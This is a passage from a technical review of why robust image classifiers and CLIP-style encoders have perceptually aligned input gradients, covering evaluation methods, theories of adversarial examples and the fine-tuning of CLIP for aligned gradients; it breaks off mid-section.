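But each logit's gradient changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla h$. If $\nabla h$ is large and traces the outline of whatever object is in the picture, every gradient map will look excellent, yet following the "cat" gradient and the "truck" gradient will produce nearly the same image. The classifier is as easy to attack as before, since its probabilities haven't changed for any input.

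*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's (2021) more general result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The paper argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attacks used in their training depend on the gradients. This argument doesn't rule out the example above, because $h$ also cancels out of the loss on attacked images.

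Finally, generated images can be recognisable without an aligned pixel gradient if something else restricts the image, as CLIPDraw's curves and distorted copies do. For a reward, the generation effect matters most of the three, because guidance and reward backpropagation follow the gradient instead of displaying it.

### Judging the gradient by eye

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, treat alignment as a qualitative property. An image can be made to look more like a cat in many ways, so there is no single correct gradient to compare against. They therefore make large changes to an image to move it towards a target class, and judge whether the changes look like that class. This tests what people care about, and readers can check the result in the printed images.

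However, two fairly good networks are hard to compare this way, and the person judging usually knows which network made which image. Researchers may also choose favourable examples, a risk that Santurkar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues reduce by showing random ones. The images also depend on more than the gradient. Using the same smoothed network, Kaur and colleagues got better-looking results by raising the target's average logit than its probability. Their main comparison also used steps of 2.8 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the others, which is unlikely to explain such a stark difference but could affect a closer comparison.

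*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses a test called DiffROAR, which needs no human judgement. The test ranks each image's pixels by the size of their gradient, keeps only the top $k$ per cent, and trains a new classifier on them. It then does the same with the bottom $k$ per cent and subtracts the second classifier's accuracy from the first's. The difference is positive if the pixels with the largest gradients are the more informative ones. On photographs of house numbers with $k$ at 10%, small robust networks beat ordinary ones by roughly 10 to 30%. Training at a larger radius increased the difference on all four datasets tested.

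This is good evidence that robust gradients highlight relevant features. But DiffROAR uses only the size of the gradient at each pixel, not its sign, so a gradient could highlight the right part of a dog and still be useless for working out how to change it.

### Comparing the gradient with a diffusion model's score

Srinivas and colleagues put a number on alignment by comparing the gradient with a reference from a diffusion model. The reference is the *score*, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which here means the direction that makes an image more typical of class $y$ fastest. (It is unrelated to a CLIP score.) A diffusion model contains a denoiser $D(x,\sigma)$, which predicts the clean image behind an image with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The score then follows from the difference between the prediction and the input:

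$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

They then treat the score and the classifier's gradient as images and compare them with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes both through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compares the resulting internal activations. Lower LPIPS means greater similarity, so they report one minus LPIPS.

On CIFAR-10 they trained networks at many levels of robustness, using adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a penalty on gradient size. With all three methods, alignment rose with robustness to a peak, then fell. In adversarially trained networks on 64 by 64 ImageNet images, both alignment and accuracy fell when robustness became excessive. The printed gradients at both extremes look worse than those in the middle, but judging by eye would probably have missed the exact position of the peak. The most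 robust encoder available may therefore not have the best-aligned gradients.

The reference has a weakness that Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge: they would prefer the gradient of an ideal classifier, which they don't have. Bayes' rule shows how the two differ:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The score is only the first term on the right. Suppose every class of bird appears against the same kinds of sky. The score includes directions that make the sky more realistic, but these cancel in the ideal classifier's gradient because the sky doesn't help identify the species. Comparing gradients with the score would therefore penalize a perfect classifier for ignoring the sky.

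The function $h$ from earlier creates a second problem. Srinivas and colleagues take gradients before the softmax, so a classifier could add a large multiple of $\log p(x)$ to every logit and its gradients would closely match the diffusion model's, without changing any decisions. Their main CIFAR-10 results use the sum of all ten logit gradients, which counts the shared part ten times. They got qualitatively the same results with a single class and a class-conditional diffusion model, but this comparison also includes the shared part. Nothing suggests that their networks learned to do this, but a high value doesn't by itself show that a classifier's decisions depend on recognisable features.

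LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well for ordinary images, but it may be less reliable for gradients. Its result may also depend on how the gradient is scaled for display. Srinivas and colleagues also relied on human judgement to choose the noise levels, picking those that gave the best-looking scores before they ran the comparison. For full-size ImageNet images, they estimated the score from copies shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, so the reference contains no finer detail.

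A learned metric is also a poor choice of training target. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested similarity metrics built on four ordinary CLIP models. The metrics were 82% to 87% accurate on unaltered images and practically 0% accurate under attack. With the better of two kinds of robust training, accuracy under attack was 72% to 82%. LPIPS was not in this comparison, but its AlexNet wasn't trained to be robust either. These findings would matter to anyone who trained a network to raise its LPIPS similarity. Srinivas and colleagues didn't, so the findings don't undermine their results.

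Robust networks look less favourable on a different measure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class and compares the directions in which they vary most with those in which natural images vary most. The overlap was about chance level in ordinary networks. It rose with robustness, but was only slightly above chance even in the most robust networks.

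This is consistent with the earlier findings, because a gradient at a photograph gives one direction at one point, while this measure covers every image the network accepts. A robust classifier could have sensible gradients near real photographs and still accept a vast number of images that resemble nothing. An optimiser that starts near a photograph may never reach these images, but one that starts elsewhere or runs for long enough might.

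### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

If robust training produces aligned gradients, perhaps training for aligned gradients also produces robustness. To find out, Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on unaltered images only, with an extra term for the direction of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_t,\ g(x,t)\big)\Big).$$

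Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $C$ is the number of classes, and $g(x,t)$ is a target gradient, a direction that should make image $x$ look more like class $t$. The target gradients came from four sources. Three give the direction from $x$ to a representative of the class: one fixed image, the average of all its training images, or its image closest to $x$. The fourth uses a diffusion model and Bayes' rule, subtracting the unconditional score from the score for class $t$ at a medium noise level. Too little noise makes the two scores almost identical, and too much makes their difference irrelevant to the image.

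They compared their method with adversarial training (AT) by measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Network | Training | Unaltered | Attack, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Attack, maximum norm 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
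| ResNet-18 | Aligned to class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned to diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| ResNet-18 | AT, Euclidean | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| ResNet-18 | AT, maximum norm | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |
| ViT | Ordinary | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| ViT | Aligned to class average | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| ViT | Aligned to diffusion model | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
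| ViT | AT, Euclidean | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |
| ViT | AT, maximum norm | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |

Alignment clearly made the networks much more robust, although the diffusion targets lowered ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy by 15 points. Adversarial training worked better than alignment on ResNet-18 against the attacks used in training. It did worse on the transformer, which Ganz and colleagues trained from scratch on a fairly small dataset, and on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. On STL, accuracy under the Euclidean attack was 65.96% with alignment to the diffusion model and about 46% with adversarial training.

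The aligned network was also more robust to attacks beyond the training radius. At a Euclidean radius of 1, ResNet-18 had 30.43% accuracy with diffusion targets and 18.81% after adversarial training at a radius of 0.5. Adding the alignment term to two existing forms of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.91 to 5.25 percentage points. As Ganz and colleagues increased $\lambda$, both robustness and alignment (judged by eye) improved.

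There is a geometric reason to expect some connection. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), which argues that classifiers with suitably aligned gradients are robust, starts from the distance between a point and a flat boundary. Suppose the logits are linear around $x$, and let $w$ be the difference between the gradients of the correct class and a rival, with $b$ the difference between their constant terms. The shortest change that makes the two classes tie has length

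$$\frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|},$$

which equals $\|x\|\,|\cos(w,x)|$ when $b = 0$. The better $w$ lines up with the image, the further an attacker has to move it. But the formula holds only while the network stays linear, and it concerns alignment with the image itself, which is not the same as alignment with human perception.

The experiments also leave it unclear whether the human-like quality of the gradients is what makes the models robust. Penalising the size of gradients is known to make models more robust, whatever the gradients' direction. Ganz and colleagues point out that the cosine term doesn't depend on gradient size, but training could still have made the gradients smaller indirectly, and they don't report gradient sizes.

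The class-average target $r_t - x$, where $r_t$ is the average image of class $t$, is exactly the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_t\|^2$. A network whose gradients matched this target everywhere, in length as well as direction, would classify an image by its distance to each class average, perhaps with a fixed bonus for some classes. Such a classifier has flat boundaries and would be crude but hard to fool with small changes. On ResNet-18, these blurry targets gave most of the robustness that the diffusion model's targets did, which suggests that simplicity may explain much of the gain.

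The transformer results point the other way, since class averages helped much less than the diffusion model did. However, Ganz and colleagues chose the best $\lambda$ separately for each target. On the transformer it was 0.1 for class averages and 3 for the diffusion model, so the diffusion model's targets also had thirty times the weight in training. Aligning gradients with smooth but meaningless patterns, with equal weights, would help separate the two explanations, but the paper includes no such control.

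## Why ordinary encoders lack aligned gradients

An ordinary classifier labels unaltered photographs at least as well as a robust one, yet its input gradient looks like noise. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that the network uses faint patterns in photographs that predict the label but that people don't notice. The other is that the network reacts to changes that never occur in photographs, because nothing in its training discouraged this.

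An encoder used as a reward has to lose some accuracy to get rid of the noise-like part of its gradient if that part reflects useful patterns, but should lose none if it reflects changes that no real image contains. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, so it may not fully apply to CLIP and CLAP.

### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the first explanation. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ in some permitted set $\Delta$:

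$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label, but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. If a faint texture predicts "dog" as well as floppy ears do, training does not favor the ears.

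Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which the effect on the gradient can be calculated. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For example, suppose an image has only two coordinates, with $\mu = (1,\ 0.1)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The coordinates are equally useful because each has a mean one standard deviation from zero. But the gradient is $(1,\ 10)$, which is 79 degrees away from the line between the class means. It points almost entirely along the second coordinate because a small change there is as informative as a large change in the first.

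In this model, adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the perturbation radius. The added multiple of the identity matrix matters most in directions with little variance. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the gradient in the example becomes $(0.84,\ 0.73)$ and the angle falls to 35 degrees. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered data also falls, from 92% to 86%, because it now makes less use of good evidence.

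Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by altering each training photograph slightly, so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen target label, and then using that label for training. A photograph of a dog, for example, still looked normal to a person but was now labelled "frog". They trained a new classifier from scratch on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real photographs.

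The table gives the new network's accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet photographs were grouped into broad classes.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered towards the next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the stricter test. Every dog in that CIFAR-10 training set has the label "frog", so a network that learned to recognise visible dogs would label the test dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must often have relied on the alterations instead of the visible animal.

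### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Altering a photograph towards a random class could add faint traces of features that people do use, such as a slight shift towards the blue backgrounds of aeroplane photographs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-class photographs, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share than Goh suggests. Trained on the next-class photographs, the classifier got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain that stricter result.

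Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the altered photographs merely pass on what the first network had learned, and showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of mislabelled data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely accept this description, and add that the new network would do badly on real photographs if what it learned were useless there. This seems right, and it makes the two descriptions hard to tell apart.

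*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that adversarial examples can also exist without useful features. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, it fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. But it fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class relabelling with these images, a network trained on them got 2.5% of the real test photographs right, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack.

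Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Its images are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost all test images.

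Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to attribute only some adversarial examples to useful features, and that fixing accidental flaws in networks therefore won't remove them all.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each kind is. It calls examples that don't rely on features "adversarial bugs", and counts an example as a bug if the alteration barely changes the combined output of four other networks trained in the same way from different random starts. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger alterations mostly used features.

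Crawford and colleagues also cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images at random, as they had done with the network's training images. When distorted this way, 95% of the images from an ordinary attack of 16/255 kept their false label. Of the images designed not to fool other networks, only 4% kept it, and 86% returned to the correct label. If CLIP behaves similarly, scoring distorted copies, as CLIPDraw does, should remove bugs but leave many non-robust features. That could be why optimising pixels with distorted copies still produced textures without coherent shapes.

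The features account also predicts that removing non-robust features from the training photographs should make an ordinarily trained network robust. This prediction has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each photograph so that it matched the original only in the features used by a robust network, and training on these photographs produced a fairly robust classifier. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy under an attack of 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt photographs still contain non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reports little robustness under strong attacks, and concludes that the data may not be the only source of the weakness.

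### Changes that no photograph contains

Nakkiran sketches the gradient as the sum of a part made of features and an essentially random part that points away from natural images. Srinivas and colleagues develop a similar idea into a mathematical account of perceptually aligned gradients.

Random pixels almost never look like a photograph. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie close to a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph $x$, such as turning a head slightly or making the light warmer, produce other natural images. These changes form the *tangent space*, the flat approximation to the surface at $x$. Let the matrix $P$ project any change onto this space, and let $P^\perp = I - P$ keep only the part perpendicular to it. A change within the tangent space is *on-manifold*, and a perpendicular change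 is *off-manifold*.

To define *relative off-manifold robustness*, Srinivas and colleagues add random noise $u$ to the image and compare the effect of its off-manifold part with the effect of all of it. A network output $f$ is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+P^\perp u)-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\le\rho_1 .$$

They define *on-manifold gradient alignment* by the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. With $g=\nabla_x f(x)$, the output has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

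$$\frac{\|g-Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2}\le\rho_2 .$$

This ratio is 0 for a gradient that lies entirely in the tangent space and 1 for one that lies entirely outside it.

Their equivalence theorem is that the two ratios become equal as Gaussian noise shrinks to zero. The proof starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, $f(x+u)-f(x)\approx g\cdot u$. If each coordinate of $u$ is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

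$$\mathbb{E}(g\cdot u)^2 = g^\top\,\mathbb{E}(uu^\top)\,g=\sigma^2\|g\|^2 .$$

For off-manifold noise, $g\cdot(P^\perp u)=(P^\perp g)\cdot u$, so the same calculation gives $\sigma^2\|P^\perp g\|^2$. Dividing this by $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$ gives $\|P^\perp g\|^2/\|g\|^2$, the ratio in the definition of gradient alignment.

For larger noise, the result depends on the manifold's curvature, since a long enough straight step off the manifold could meet it again elsewhere. Even for small noise, the theorem is closer to a restatement than an explanation. A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, so if most of that sensitivity is on-manifold, most of the gradient must be too. It is harder to explain why ordinary training leaves so much off-manifold sensitivity.

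### A worked example

Even slight sensitivity to off-manifold directions is a problem because there are so many of them. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in CLIP.

Take an image with 150,528 pixel values, CLIP's common input size. Suppose that 100 perpendicular directions are on-manifold and that the score has a slope of 0.1 along each of them. Along each of the other 150,428 directions, the slope is only 0.01. The squared length of the gradient is then

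$$100\times0.1^2+150{,}428\times0.01^2\approx 1+15.04 .$$

The network is ten times as sensitive to each natural change as to each unnatural one, yet only 6% of its squared gradient is on-manifold. So when an image moves a small step along the gradient, 94% of the gain in score comes from changes that lead away from natural images.

If the slopes of 0.01 are cut to 0.001 and the others stay the same, the sum becomes $1+0.15$ and the on-manifold share rises to 87%. The network responds to natural changes exactly as before, but its gradient now points mostly along them.

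A random direction would have an on-manifold share of 100 in 150,528, or 0.07%. The first gradient's 6% is almost a hundred times that, although the picture would still be mostly noise. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for real networks. It measures the length of the gradient's tangent part as a fraction of the gradient's whole length. For a random direction, this fraction is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold and $d$ is the number of pixel values. Ordinary gradients were above this baseline on all six of the paper's image datasets, but still had much room for improvement.

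When Bordt and colleagues separated the tangent and perpendicular parts of the gradient for handwritten digits, the tangent part was usually easy to interpret. For a 3, it had negative values where extra strokes would complete an 8. The perpendicular part consisted of unrelated spots. When they enlarged the digits from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds pixels but no new kinds of digit, the tangent fraction fell. They conjecture that alignment gets harder as $k/d$ shrinks, which would make it hard for an encoder with inputs as large as CLIP's.

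### Where the off-manifold sensitivity comes from

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that unaligned gradients can arise in a small network when all the training data lie in a linear subspace. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector by adding multiples of training inputs, so it can only change the vector within that subspace. The perpendicular part keeps its random starting value throughout training. This part doesn't affect the network's output on the training data, but it does affect the output on inputs outside the subspace.

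At any point in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the input gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,a\,b},$$

where $a$ is the fraction of neurons that are active and $b$ is the fraction of directions perpendicular to the data. With half the neurons active and $b=0.97$, this is about 0.49. Melamed and colleagues show that CIFAR-10 comes fairly close to having such a large $b$, since 98 of its 3,072 directions contain 90% of the variance. When the perpendicular directions greatly outnumber the neurons, they also prove that a single small off-manifold change can flip the labels of many inputs.

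This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to the usual image networks. Convolutional networks often start with filters that cover only a few pixels, and real photographs probably vary at least slightly in every direction such a filter can detect. But training may do little to correct sensitivity in directions where photographs vary very little. Bordt and colleagues found that alignment got worse as an ordinary network fitted its labels more closely, so longer training alone doesn't solve the problem. Good accuracy on new images doesn't guarantee alignment either.

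### Why a uniform penalty acts mainly off the manifold

Robust training usually treats all directions alike. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient, for example, splits into two parts with the same weight:

$$\lambda\|g\|^2=\lambda\|Pg\|^2+\lambda\|P^\perp g\|^2 .$$

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss creates the imbalance. A network needs some on-manifold slope to tell cats from dogs, so reducing that slope too far makes it worse at its task. The off-manifold slope does not help classify natural images, so training can reduce it without hurting performance on them.

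The effect is exact in linear regression. Suppose the correct weights are $w^*$, the data have variance $s_j^2$ along direction $j$ and no correlation between directions, and training minimises the squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$. The solution is

$$w_j=\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\,w_j^* .$$

If the data never vary along direction $j$, then $s_j=0$ and any positive penalty reduces the weight to zero. Without the penalty, that weight would keep its starting value, as in Melamed and colleagues' network. The penalty barely changes weights along directions with large variance until $\lambda$ becomes comparable to $s_j^2$. Melamed and colleagues also prove that either a weight penalty or smaller starting weights can make their network more robust.

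Adversarial training with a small radius has a similar effect. The worst input change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the length of the loss's gradient, so training against it also discourages steep slopes in every direction. But Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks, and they rely on experiments instead.

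### Signal and distractor

A gradient can lie in the tangent space and still be unhelpful. Changing the grass behind a dog to sand gives another natural photograph, but it doesn't make the dog look more like a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a *signal*, the pixels that are informative about the label, and a *distractor*, the pixels that are statistically independent of it.

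They then prove in general what the earlier example of birds against the sky illustrated. The ideal, or Bayes-optimal, classifier knows the true probability of each class for every image, and its gradient for class $i$ is

$$\nabla_x\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j).$$

Each gradient on the right lies in the tangent space, so the left side does too. The distractor looks the same for every class, so it contributes the same vector $d$ to each gradient. The class probabilities add up to 1, so these contributions cancel, $d-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,d=0$. Following the optimal classifier's gradient therefore changes only the signal.

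Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they have this property. The theorem doesn't prove this hypothesis, which is about people as well as networks. As a partial test, they trained networks on handwritten digits with a letter "A" placed above or below each digit as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

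### Three regimes of robustness

To explain why alignment on CIFAR-10 rises with robustness and then falls, Srinivas and colleagues used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each photograph. They then added random noise of a fixed length, either within the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much each network's output changed. Their results fall into three regimes:

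- **Weak robustness.** With little or no robust training, the networks are accurate but react more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Their gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With more robust training, the off-manifold sensitivity falls steadily while the on-manifold sensitivity stays roughly constant. The networks are still accurate, and their gradients are perceptually aligned.
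- **Excessive robustness.** With still more, the on-manifold sensitivity starts to fall as well. Accuracy drops steeply along with it, and the gradients lose their alignment.

All three kinds of robust training tested showed a similar pattern. Accuracy and alignment also fell together on the small ImageNet images, but the separate on- and off-manifold measurements come from CIFAR-10.

In the worked example, too much robustness can undo the gain. After the off-manifold slopes fell to 0.001, 87% of the squared gradient was on-manifold. If more training then cuts the on-manifold slopes from 0.1 to 0.01, the share returns to 6%, because every slope is now a tenth of its original size and the gradient points in its original direction.

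The noise measurements make gradients look better aligned than the formal definition would. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and the estimated tangent space has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 off-manifold directions. If a network is equally sensitive to on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same length, only about 4% of its squared gradient is on-manifold. For that share to reach half, the network has to be almost five times as sensitive to on-manifold noise as to off-manifold noise. A network can therefore be less sensitive to off-manifold noise and still have a mostly off-manifold gradient.

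This also appears to conflict with the earlier measurements. If ordinary networks react more strongly to off-manifold noise, their gradients should be less aligned with the tangent space than a random direction would be, but Bordt and colleagues found them more aligned, including on CIFAR-10. Differences in set-up could explain this, since Bordt and colleagues trained their networks on images reconstructed by an autoencoder, and Srinivas and colleagues used noise of a finite size. The overall trend is probably more reliable than the exact point at which one regime changes to the next.

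### Where the two accounts agree and differ

According to both accounts, ordinary training does not turn a network's gradient towards changes that people recognise, but limiting the network's sensitivity does. In the regression formula, off-manifold sensitivity corresponds to a direction with no variance, and a non-robust feature corresponds to a direction with little variance but a large correct weight. A penalty shrinks the weights in both directions, and shrinking the correct weight reduces accuracy somewhat.

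The accounts differ on when robust training should lower accuracy. If ordinary gradients mostly reflect useful patterns, accuracy should fall as soon as training starts to suppress those patterns. If they mostly reflect off-manifold sensitivity, accuracy should hold up until on-manifold sensitivity falls. The CIFAR-10 curves fit the off-manifold account better. But in the experiments of Ganz and colleagues, adversarial training at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 already lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about seven points. Either such training removes useful patterns or that radius is already close to excessive.

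The two accounts also differ on whether an exploit should work on other networks. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same useful patterns, so adversarial changes based on those patterns should carry over, while changes that exploit sensitivity left over from one network's random starting weights should not. Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues found examples of both kinds, so neither account is complete. A held-out scorer could therefore easily catch an accidental off-manifold exploit of a reward model but miss one based on a non-robust feature that both models had learned.

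It is hard to say how much each contributes to the noise-like gradient. An autoencoder with 128 numbers can't reproduce every fine texture. If it leaves out a faint texture that helps to identify frogs, that texture counts as off-manifold in the experiment, even though it occurs in real photographs. On CIFAR-10, 216 directions contain 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 contain the remaining 5%, some of which may well be predictive.

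The formal definition of a non-robust feature also covers robust features with an off-manifold flaw. Nakkiran points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. One way to make this counterpart is to add a large multiple of an off-manifold coordinate that is zero for every photograph. The sum is still useful but easy to reverse, so it counts as non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue from their stricter relabelling result that such features cannot be the full explanation, because a network trained on them would have learned to connect the visible animal with the wrong label and would have failed on real photographs.

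### From classifiers to CLIP and CLAP

CLIP's training puts few constraints on how the encoder treats images unlike its data. The contrastive loss includes false pairs, but these combine a real image with another image's real caption. Pictures of meaningless texture appear only if someone has put them on the internet with a caption. Melamed and colleagues' mechanism doesn't depend on class labels, because with plain gradient descent, any loss changes the first layer's weights only in directions that occur in its inputs. CLIP is therefore plausibly very sensitive to off-manifold changes, and its poor performance under attack is consistent with this. But none of the work described here has measured CLIP's on- and off-manifold sensitivity separately.

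The theorem about Bayes-optimal classifiers concerns the probability of a label and doesn't directly cover a cosine. There is an idealised connection between them. If the encoders could represent any function, CLIP's loss would be lowest when the scaled cosine between image $x$ and text $t$ satisfied

$$\tau\,c(x,t)=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}+\text{constant}.$$

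The term $p(t)$ doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient would be $\nabla_x\log p(t\mid x)$, as for an optimal classifier with texts instead of classes. CLIP's loss also prevents the model from adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit, as a classifier can, because half of the loss compares different images for the same text.

Real encoders are far from this ideal. A cosine can't exceed 1, and embeddings of limited size may not be able to represent all the probabilities. More importantly, the ideal solution determines the score only on images that occur in the data. Ordinary classifiers can predict labels very well on real photographs and still have noisy gradients. The connection shows what a good gradient for CLIP would look like, but gives little reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

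The split into signal and distractor also becomes less clear. Captions can mention almost anything in an image, so few pixels are irrelevant to all of them. Srinivas and colleagues note that the split can already fail for a classifier with many diverse classes. If the prompt is "a dog" and the image has a dramatic sunset, an ideal CLIP might lower the score because a caption for that image would probably mention the sunset. Following its gradient would then make the sky duller. A person could recognise this change without thinking it improves the dog.

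Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether non-robust features carry over to contrastive training. They took images that contained only the features used by an ordinary classifier and trained other kinds of networks on them. One was SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns to match differently distorted copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR kept 43% of the accuracy it had with normal images, compared with 79% when the features came from a robust classifier. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between classifiers and contrastive encoders, even when both had the same architecture.

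Contrastive encoders have non-robust features too. Li and colleagues extracted them from the contrastive, masked-image and diffusion models, and these features were also of little use to networks trained in other ways. Each training method seems to have its own shortcuts. CLIP could fall between supervised encoders and other contrastive ones, because it trains contrastively but its captions often name the object, as a class label does. If the pattern holds for CLIP, a held-out scorer trained with a different objective should catch more adversarial changes than another CLIP model would.

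These experiments all used images, so we can only apply their results to CLAP by analogy. Neither account depends on the input being a picture. A sound encoder also trains only on real recordings and can use patterns that listeners don't notice. But signal and distractor have to be separated differently in sound. In a photograph, a dog usually hides whatever is behind it, so a mask can separate the two. Sounds add together, so a bark and the traffic noise behind it contribute to the same audio samples, and no choice of samples would isolate the bark. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a definition based on subspaces instead of masks would be more general, and sound would probably need one.

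## Training CLIP to have perceptually aligned gradients

CLIP was originally trained on 400 million image-text pairs, with 32 passes through the data. Few groups have the compute to repeat this with altered images, so researchers instead briefly fine-tune the image encoder of a trained CLIP model. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an encoder robust with two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute of the original training.

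Fine-tuning of this kind gives CLIP perceptually aligned gradients. It is less clear whether the fine-tuning stops an optimiser from raising the score of a bad image, because the usual method lowers the scores of good images and trains the encoder to restore those scores.

### How CLIPAG works

Ganz and Elad started from ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model whose image encoder is a transformer that processes the image in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. They fine-tuned it on image-caption pairs from four public collections. Each training step has two parts:

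1. For each image $x$ in the batch, find the alteration $\delta$ that most lowers the similarity between the image and its own caption $t$, within a Euclidean radius of 1.5. The search takes five gradient steps.
2. Update the image encoder's weights so that the altered image matches its caption better.

With $f_\theta$ for the image encoder and $h$ for the text encoder, this amounts to

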